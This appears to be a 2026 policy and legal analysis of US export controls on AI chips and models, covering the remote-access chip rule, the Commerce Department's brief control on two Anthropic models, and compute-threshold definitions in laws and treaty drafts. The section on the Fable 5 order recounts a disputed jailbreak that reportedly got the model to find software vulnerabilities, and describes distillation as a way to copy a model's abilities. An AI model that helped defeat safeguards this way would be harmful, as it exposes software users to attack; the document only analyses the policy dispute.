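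An operator also cannot avoid the rule by buying a foreign-made server with American chips inside. The EAR often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American content, but BIS removed that exemption here.

Data centres that exceeded the threshold before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That is a strange penalty for breaking a rule, and it may reflect doubt about whether continuing an existing service counts as a transfer. Morrison Foerster call some of the bureau's claims about whether earlier deployments were legal "significant but contestable".

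BIS presents this as "a logical extension of existing controls", because a company that may not buy the chips without a licence should not be able to rent them without one. It argues that large amounts of computing power can be used to train and run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. This is much the same concern as in the statement of May 2025, but the exporter no longer has to know about any weapon for the control to apply. It only has to know where the customer is headquartered and how many chips are involved, which contracts and company registers usually show.

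### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement still depends partly on purpose, because it exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security.

Recommender systems run on the same chips as language models, and developers increasingly build both from the same kinds of neural network. Inspecting the servers in a data centre therefore would not show which one a tenant is training. The operator would have to examine the tenant's code, data or logs, which cloud customers normally keep private, or rely on a promise in the contract. A tenant could also train a recommender for most of the week and a language model at the weekend.

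ByteDance is an especially difficult case because it does both kinds of work on a huge scale. It owns TikTok, whose recommender system is one of the best known in the world, and it also develops advanced language models. According to Parekh, it reportedly accounts for nearly 70 per cent of the business of DayOne, another data centre company. Whether the rule affects much of that business may depend on how ByteDance describes its workloads and what evidence BIS will accept.

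Without the exemption, the rule would have cut off a great deal of ordinary commerce that nobody regards as dangerous. But the exemption depends on a program's purpose, which is harder to verify than the chip counts and ownership records that the other parts of § 744.24 rely on.

### Other objections to the rule

Operators now have to investigate more than the company that signs the contract. BIS expects "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership, which may run through several holding companies in different countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that a firm must also find out who ultimately uses the computing power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), published before the rule, predicted that limits on remote access would require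 more compliance work because officials would have to track how chips are used over time as well as individual shipments.

Splitting a job across unrelated providers is harder to prevent than splitting it across one provider's sites. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H200s in Norway and another 700 in Finland from unrelated companies. The developer could connect them with its own software, though the job would run more slowly. An official could argue that this makes them linked data centres. But the providers may not know about each other's contracts, and a provider without that knowledge needs no licence. BIS would have to discover the arrangement and inform them. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of aggregation to be key issues for industry in the public comments, due by 19 January 2027.

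Data centres inside the United States are a further gap. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. A sale within the United States is not an export, so § 744.24 does not apply.

The rule is also in tension with the policy on direct sales. The Institute for Progress estimates that the January 2026 rule on sales to China could permit exports of up to one million chips, most of them H200s, yet the same administration now wants to review the rental of 760 chips. The two policies are formally consistent, since both require a licence and BIS decides applications under § 744.24 case by case. They differ in how much the government learns about each customer, and if it approves most applications of both kinds, it will mainly gain that information.

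### Smuggling and the five new countries

Smuggling chips was illegal even before November 2026, when renting them was still legal. The largest alleged smuggling case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials suspect it of passing Nvidia chips to China. According to Parekh, records seen by the Wall Street Journal show Megaspeed arranging to send nearly $12 billion of chips to companies there. The records do not show what was delivered. In a separate case, prosecutors have indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, who has pleaded not guilty.

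Nanos and colleagues argue that the total is much larger, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, or roughly a million chips at about 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling. Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first sends them, so the difference consists of servers that travelled through other countries. The servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary machines.

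These figures are good evidence that many expensive servers reach China indirectly. They are weaker evidence for the total, because the customs category includes ordinary servers and does not show which chips the servers contain or whether anyone had a licence. The estimate of 1.5 gigawatts also relies on private data.

Since the manufacturer of a smuggled chip may know only the first buyer, BIS added a requirement that applies regardless of what the exporter knows. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. Bureaucracy Times objects that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for its choice of countries.

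Companies reacted quickly to the rule. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had reportedly suspended loans for related projects. The rule's end-use control and its destination-based licence requirement arrived together, so nobody can yet say how much each contributed to this reaction.

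### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. As AsiaOne (2026) reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The American rule, by contrast, restricts remote access to chips. The Chinese draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Both exclusions depend on how foreigners get the technology, not on what they intend to do with it. The commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse, but it can already use the catch-all in Article 12 of the Export Control Law to address suspected end uses.

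## What happened when a catch-all power was used on two AI models?

In June 2026 BIS was not enforcing any control-list entry that covered an AI model. It had not enforced the entry for model weights, 4E091, since it gave up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule a year earlier. The Commerce Department instead used one of the catch-all controls in Part 744 on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5. Anthropic had kept Mythos, the stronger model, from wide release because of its hacking abilities. Fable 5, launched on 9 June, was a public version with safeguards meant to stop it from doing cybersecurity tasks.

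### Eighteen days in June

The "is informed" letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, although the regulations assign such notices to a deputy assistant secretary. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring Mythos 5 or Fable 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Under the EAR, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The requirement therefore also covered transfers inside the country, including those to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

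Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night but kept its other models running. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had been testing the two models, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, add that businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy.

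On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions about his legal authority, evidence and criteria, and asked for answers by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington. Its products depended on Anthropic's models, and its developers include Canadians working in Canada.

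Lutnick relaxed the control on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* describes a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter kept the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the control on both models four days later.

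| Who wants to use the models | Licence needed from 12 June | From 26 June | From 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizens and permanent residents | Neither model | Neither | Neither |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both models | Fable 5 only | Neither |
| Foreign employees of an approved organisation | Both models | Fable 5 only | Neither |
| Other foreign persons, such as Legion's Canadian developers | Both models | Both | Neither |

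The first row shows only what the law required. Americans never needed a licence, but they lost access to the models along with everyone else.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way to get a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. The government and Anthropic agree that someone reported one for Fable 5, but they disagree about how serious it was and how the company responded.

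*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version, as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. A trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, showed officials a jailbreak that Sacks said could make a cyber weapon work. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. A White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

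Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. It added that before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the British institute and several outside firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

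Parts of both accounts could be true. A technique that finds trivial flaws in one program might find serious ones in another, so a harmless demonstration does not prove the technique safe. The government also had reason to take the underlying model seriously, because Anthropic had said, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, that an early version of its top model could find serious security holes in all the main operating systems and browsers without help. But if other models on the market could do the same, restricting Fable 5 alone would have achieved little. In late July, Rasser (2026) noted in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the technical details were still unclear, as was whether any third party had checked them.

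The government's earlier dispute with Anthropic makes its judgement harder to accept on trust. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, denied in July that the decision had been "based on a phone call". He told a House committee that it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

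### The military-intelligence ground

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first was § 744.22(b) of the EAR, the notice clause in the rule on military intelligence. Reuters saw a copy of the letter, in which Lutnick cited a risk that the models would be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern.

The rule names ten countries, but Lutnick's order covered every foreigner. The best argument for that breadth is that anyone can open an account with an AI company from anywhere. A Chinese intelligence officer could sign up through a front company in Toronto, so a licence requirement for China alone would be easy to evade. Export officials use the same reasoning when they stop a shipment to a distributor in a friendly country because they expect it to end up in Russia.

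But officials have a reason to suspect the distributor, whereas Lutnick's order treated Legion's Canadian programmers and the British government's own testers as diversion risks because they were not American. By that logic, BIS could use the military-intelligence clause to control any product sold online, to everyone abroad, and the list of countries would have no effect. The order also fits the clause's wording poorly, because the clause covers specific exports, or exports of specified items to a certain end user, and "every foreign person" is a strange description of a certain end user.

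The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls the worldwide scope "without precedent". Earlier letters were considerably narrower. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department had used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before publishing a broader rule.

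### The emerging-technology ground

The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that authorizes the EAR. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Unlike the military-intelligence clause, the provision is not tied to the ten countries, so it could support a worldwide requirement.

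The House members asked whether the department had gone through the interagency process and public notice that, on their reading, § 4817 requires before officials identify something as an emerging technology. In July, Kessler testified that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, but he did not answer the question about public notice. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an "is informed" letter.

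That is a good defence of the military-intelligence ground, because the notice clauses in Part 744 exist so that officials can act quickly. It is a weaker defence of the emerging-technology ground, because the members based that objection on the statute, not on the usual practice with letters. The government could argue that an *interim* control is by nature imposed before the full process is complete. The members could reply that the process decides which technologies qualify, so without it there is nothing to control in the interim.

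Lutnick needed both provisions because neither gave him both speed and breadth. The notice clause let him act the same evening but applied only to ten countries and a single kind of end use. The emerging-technology power was broad enough but seemed to call for a slower procedure. A court might have let the government combine them, or it might have held that they were insufficient even together.

### Is using a model an export?

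Both provisions regulate exports, re-exports and transfers of an item. When a programmer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model processes it on Anthropic's servers and returns an answer, but the model itself stays where it is. If this is not an export, neither provision covers it, however dangerous the user may be.

The EAR's "deemed export" rule also treats some transactions inside the United States as exports. For example, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule was written with engineers and blueprints in mind. Lutnick's order covered both sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreigners in the United States.

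Earlier BIS practice points against him. The bureau issued advisory opinions in 2009 and 2014 that put cloud computing outside the EAR, and a related opinion in 2011. Mayer Brown reads the three together to mean that remote access to software is not an export unless the user also receives technology or source code. Companies have relied on the opinions for years, and they were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

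Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. On this reading, the user is like a customer who sends a sample to a laboratory and gets a report back without acquiring the laboratory's equipment.

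The government has at least three answers, and they are of uneven strength.

Rozenshtein thinks the model weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. Anyone who obtains them and has enough computing power can run a copy of the model. A catch-all can apply to unlisted technology, so it could plausibly apply to a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights. Ordinary users never receive the weights, so the argument justifies restricting only a small number of employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the jailbreak. Lutnick's legal claim was probably strongest for Anthropic's foreign staff, but they were among the first people he exempted, on 26 June.

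A more ambitious argument is that the model's *answers* are the export. The EAR define technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using a controlled item. If Fable 5 told a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, that answer might itself be technology, and the user would plainly have received it. This argument avoids the difficulty about release, and it fits the government's actual worry better than an argument based on the weights.

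It also covers less than Lutnick's order did. Most of what hundreds of millions of people ask a model for, such as recipes and translations, is not technology in this sense. Harvard Law Review points out that the order concerned the models rather than particular answers, and did not name any controlled items that the answers might help to make. An answer that nobody has asked for yet is also only potential access. The hacking-tool entries exempt technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability, and if Anthropic's description of the jailbreak is right, that exemption might cover some of the answers the jailbreak produced.

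Under this theory, to justify a complete ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers. The legal question therefore depends on the factual dispute about the jailbreak.

The last argument concerns distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, have copied abilities from its models this way. The government could argue that if access lets a competitor rebuild much of the model, then giving access amounts to transferring the technology gradually.

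Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it to object code, which machines run. A skilled engineer can laboriously recover part of the source code from the object code, but the deemed export rule still excludes object code. If that possibility does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with a model a release.

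The comparison is good but not conclusive. Distillation at scale may be cheaper and more useful than reverse-engineering a program, and a court could decide that the difference matters. Even then, the argument would apply to customers who send enormous numbers of systematic queries, whom Anthropic can look for in its logs, and not to a lawyer drafting a contract.

Anthropic had another possible defence. The EAR exclude software that has been widely disseminated, and Fable 5 was on general release. But Anthropic had let the public use the model while keeping the model itself secret. It is also awkward to argue both that offering access does not release the technology to users and that it publishes the technology to the world.

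### The lawsuit and the bill

Legion's lawsuit might have settled some of this. Legion argued that the order went beyond what any statute allowed, including the emergency sanctions law, which protects the free flow of "informational materials". It also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February 2026, and Rasser describes the doctrine as central to that decision.

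No court ruled on these arguments. Legion dropped the case once the models came back, its lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Its complaint had described the damage as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", but the restriction lasted less than three weeks, and the suit was a week old when it ended. Short controls are hard to challenge because the people they harm have little to gain from a judgment after access returns. If they drop their cases, the government keeps its interpretation.

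Congress was already considering whether BIS should have the power that Lutnick used. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the 2018 statute. It would allow controls where a foreign person's use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still pending at the end of June. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

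Critics of the letter treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power, since Congress would have little need to grant a power the bureau already had. The inference is fair but modest, because legislators often pass laws to remove doubt. In a statement from the Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025), the bill's Senate sponsors complained only that the 2018 statute "does not explicitly address" remote access. Their main concern was also Chinese companies renting chips, not foreigners using a chatbot.

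BIS's own conduct in November, five months after Lutnick's letter, is at least as telling. The bureau wrote a major rule that did not depend on his interpretation. The rule restricted the rental of computing power to Chinese companies by regulating the chips going into the data centres, and it left BIS's old position on cloud services in place. If remote access were already an export, BIS could have regulated the rental directly.

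### A control with no definition

The letter's great advantage for the government was speed. Rasser describes a gap of about 24 hours between Amazon's warning and the order, and Anthropic switched the models off within hours of receiving it. No one had to define a frontier model or set a training compute threshold first. A threshold would not have helped, because the alleged danger came from a flaw in the safeguards, and training compute does not measure whether safeguards work.

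Without a definition, other developers also could not tell what to fix to avoid the same treatment. The House members asked whether the worrying ability was unique to Anthropic's models, whether officials had tested competitors to the same standard, and what would persuade the department to lift the requirement. The second letter gave no general criteria either. It referred to "significant progress" and appropriate safeguards, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

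Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical parameters that concern it and publish them in the temporary 0Y521 series, where it put the satellite-imagery software in 2020. That would give every developer the same notice. It would also have the same weakness as the 2020 entry, which a programmer could escape by leaving out one of the listed features.

The control's effects went far beyond military intelligence because of how people buy access to a model. A pump exporter at least has a delivery address. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that a cloud model has no physical stock to trace and no site to visit, and that customers register with little more than an email address. Anthropic had no quick way to tell a Canadian user in San Jose from an American one, so a rule about foreigners led to a shutdown for everyone. An order limited to the ten countries would have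 been easier to carry out, for example by checking billing details and network locations, though a competent intelligence service could evade those checks.

Rasser objects that officials had no measured response available. He proposes a statutory agency with a range of remedies. A narrow jailbreak might lead only to a repair and closer monitoring, while bypassing the safeguards on a dangerous ability could justify temporary limits on access. In an emergency the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and 30 days to publish a written decision, and its orders would lapse if it missed the deadlines. Anthropic had also said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. Under either approach the government would lose some of the speed and secrecy that made the letter useful, and a 72-hour check could still be wrong.

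The letter also affected companies that did not receive it. According to Mayer Brown, on 26 June another developer previewed its new models to officials and, at their request, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The developer called this a short-term step. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for such previews and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. At the July hearing a congressman asked Kessler what would happen if the next company did not volunteer. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

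## Could intent or design language back up numerical definitions of frontier AI?

A training compute threshold gives developers the notice that Lutnick's letter did not, but it also lets them plan around the number.

### Getting under a compute threshold

Regulators would rather go by what a model can do, but they often learn this only after the developer has trained or even released the model (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). They instead count the operations used in training, because a model's ability usually rises with that number.

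Several techniques weaken that link. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much training compute each one saves. Distillation from a stronger model can cut training compute to as little as about a tenth. Enlarging a finished model and continuing to train it saves 20 to 76 per cent compared with starting again. A model that uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute for each answer can often match one that had about 100 times as much training compute. These estimates are rough because they come from experiments designed for other purposes.

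A threshold also goes out of date when nobody is trying to evade it. Leahy and Alfour's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-2 may have cost $43,000, while training an equivalent model now costs about $73. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, which do not change the number of operations needed, but the rest comes from better methods, which reduce it.

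Some dangerous systems are far below a frontier threshold. Gupta and Reddie point out in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that Ukraine's army uses AI models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. Closing loopholes in the definition of frontier AI would not subject these systems to controls, and a law on frontier AI is probably the wrong way to regulate them.

### What counts as training?

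Suppose a law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer uses 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for initial training on a huge and varied body of text. It uses another 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> for later training, in which the model practises tasks and the software reinforces whatever succeeds. The total is 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, but the developer says the later training only refined a finished model and should not count.

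President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the same threshold but did not specify whether later training counted. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered later training of at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but only if the starting model had already been trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup>. As Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill, it would not have covered this model.

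California's next attempt, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It closed the gap by counting the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes along with the compute used for the original training run, so the developer's argument fails under it.

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It did not specify whether later training counted. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, whereas SB 53 does not mention distillation. Governor Hochul signed the act on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law.

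The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the initial training alone is nine times that. The act counts "cumulative" training compute. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, extends the count to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". If the European threshold were 10<sup>26</sup>, this developer could argue that it had intended the later training to make the model safer or more polite, not more capable. The act's numerical definition therefore already relies partly on intent, which gives developers a way to lower their count.

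Pistillo and Villalobos propose a rule that ignores the developer's intentions. Later training would count once it exceeded 15 per cent of the original amount. They start from a finding that a model's error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. The smallest improvement they can distinguish from chance is about 2 per cent, which requires multiplying compute by:

0.98<sup>−1/0.15</sup> ≈ 1.144

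That is an increase of 14.4 per cent, which they round up. The developer's later training is 56 per cent of the original, so it counts. A developer that stayed just below 15 per cent could exceed the threshold by no more than 15 per cent. The formula's weakness is that it describes initial training, and some later training is much more efficient. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved results on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute.

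| Rule | Later training | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Not specified | Unclear |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Counts only if the starting model is over 10<sup>26</sup> | Not covered |
| SB 53 | Counts | Covered |
| EU AI Act | Counts if intended to enhance capabilities before deployment | Covered by the initial training alone |
| Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal | Counts above 15 per cent of the original | Covered |

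Other proposals would count even more computation. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, suggests adding up every computation that could have changed a given answer, including data preparation and producing the answer itself. Under that wording, a distilled model's total would include much of the compute behind the stronger model it learned from. The distiller may be unable to find that figure because competitors keep it secret. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports continuing disagreement about whether to count the compute used for later training and for running models.

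An early draft of SB 1047 avoided this accounting. It covered any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well, on common benchmarks, as a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024. This would cover distilled and more efficient models without any inquiry into motive. But the standard would stay fixed at 2024 performance, so it would eventually cover ordinary models.

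A sentence in the law on what to count therefore settles this developer's case. To see what a backstop could add, suppose the law lacks that sentence, as the 2023 order did. No court or agency has ruled on such a model, so the results for this developer under each backstop are inferences from the wording of the rules.

### Is the model "specially designed"?

Under paragraph (a)(1) of the 2013 US definition of "specially designed", an item's properties must be "peculiarly responsible" for something that the control list entry describes. If the entry says only "trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations", the paragraph has nothing to apply to, because that number describes how the developer made the model, not what it can do. The entry would have to list a capability, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software.

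Suppose a control list named hacking as a capability. An engineer can point to the code that does the hacking in a purpose-built tool, but a general-purpose model uses the same weights to find a flaw in a browser and to translate recipes. If the developer had spent most of the 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations training the model to break into computers, officials could argue that this training was peculiarly responsible for the listed capability. Their case would be much weaker if the model had practised ordinary programming and become good at hacking as a by-product.

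Paragraph (a)(2) would catch the model more easily, since it covers software for use in or with any listed product, and advanced AI chips are listed. But the general-purpose release would probably then exempt the model, since its developer had no particular type of product in mind. Officials might answer that the developer had AI chips in mind. The developer could then rely on the release for software developed for both listed and unlisted products, if it had documented that it also expected the model to run on less powerful processors.

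The result could change if officials classified the weights as technology, as they did in the short-lived entry 4E091. Neither the releases nor (a)(2) covers technology, so the result would again depend entirely on (a)(1), and therefore on a listed capability.

The 2013 definition fails here because it was meant to separate military parts from civilian ones, and a part with many uses was probably civilian. With frontier AI, the breadth of a model's abilities is one of the main reasons for concern. SB 53 reverses the design test by covering only foundation models, which it defines as models trained on broad data, adaptable to a wide range of tasks and "designed for generality of output". This developer could hardly deny that its model was designed that way. A developer that sold its model purely as a coding assistant might deny it, and officials could check that claim against the training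 data and the model's performance on other tasks.

A design clause could also apply to the training plan, treating two stages of training as one if the developer had planned them together to stay below the threshold. A memo proposing to stop at 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> and call the rest refinement would be as damaging as Subilia's letter in the Lachman case. Without such a memo, the developer could say, perhaps truthfully, that it decided on the second stage only after seeing the results of the first.

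One proposed AI treaty shows the limits of design wording. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. The draft defines AI chips as chips "designed primarily for AI computations" and adds that other hardware may count if people can repurpose it. In their notes, they acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from others. The working rule is numerical and requires governments to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

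Scher and colleagues also looked at the international protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans lasers "specifically designed, as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions" to blind people permanently. That wording settles the question of exclusive use that American courts argued over for years. But they considered it too weak for AI, because it does not stop anyone from making the prohibited thing by accident. A developer that wanted only a better assistant could train something much more dangerous, and a clause about design aims would not apply.

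### Purpose and quantity in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best precedent for a ban based on intent. It treats all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

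The convention also has lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check. A chemical can be a weapon without being on these lists. The Novichok nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was not on them, and the parties added its chemical family the following year. Chlorine is still not listed because factories and waterworks use so much of it, but it was a chemical weapon when Syrian forces dropped it on towns.

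The words about types and quantities make the criterion usable. Inspectors cannot observe a purpose, but they can check whether the stored chemicals fit the claimed one. A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of nerve agent, but it could not justify holding ten tonnes.

An AI agreement could borrow this structure by prohibiting large-scale training unless the developer intended it for a permitted purpose and the data, methods and amount of compute were consistent with that purpose. This would suit an arrangement like MAGIC, under which outside developers could build only narrow systems. Suppose the developer in the worked case says its model is for designing proteins. ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, took about 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so the developer would need a good explanation for using 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and for a training set full of novels and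 computer code. Stopping at 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> would not help the developer, because that is also far more than the stated purpose appears to need.

The criterion helps much less if the developer says it is building a general assistant. If the agreement permits general assistants, almost any amount of compute is consistent with that purpose. If it prohibits them, the developer has admitted a violation, and the amount of compute does not matter. The criterion can therefore separate narrow AI from general AI, but an agreement that permits some general models and prohibits stronger ones still needs a numerical threshold or a capability test.

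Quantity is also weaker evidence of purpose in AI than in chemistry. A soap factory can use only so much triethanolamine, but extra compute nearly always makes a model a little better, so a developer can usually give an honest reason for wanting more. Inspectors would have to keep revising their estimates of how much compute a protein model needs as methods improve.

### Intent in proposals to ban superintelligence

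Early treaty proposals relied mainly on numbers. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would have stopped development of systems above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and regulated those above 10<sup>21</sup>.

The MIRI draft of 2025 combines numerical limits with a presumption about intent. It bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. It sets a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> for later training, mainly to stop people from improving models that existed before the agreement. Anyone who breaks these limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

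The developer in the worked case would break the ban with its initial training. If its training were scaled down a hundredfold to match the scale of the draft's limits, it would use 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in the first stage and 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> in the second. The first stage would be under the main limit, but the second would be five times the limit for later training. The developer could split the second stage into six smaller runs, and the draft does not clearly require anyone to add them together. Each run would still need approval, so inspectors could notice the splitting and refuse.

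Under the presumption, governments don't have to prove what a developer intended. But it applies only once someone has broken a limit, so it makes violations more serious without covering anything new below the threshold. Article I does apply below the threshold, where it forbids any development of superintelligence and any activity described in the rest of the agreement that would "materially advance" toward it.

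*A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes to stop AI systems from improving other AI systems. To spare ordinary software, it limits this rule to "found systems", meaning systems found by a mathematical optimisation process rather than written by people. One reader objected that the term covers nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. The objection is sound if the term has to pick out dangerous systems. A definition based on origin can separate AI from hand-written software, but both stages of the worked case produce a "found system", and so does training a spam filter.

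ControlAI's more recent work proposes banning superintelligence itself and treating its "precursors", such as chips and today's models, as dual-use items to monitor and restrict. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* follows this plan. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in Parliament, though Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such private members' bills very rarely become law.

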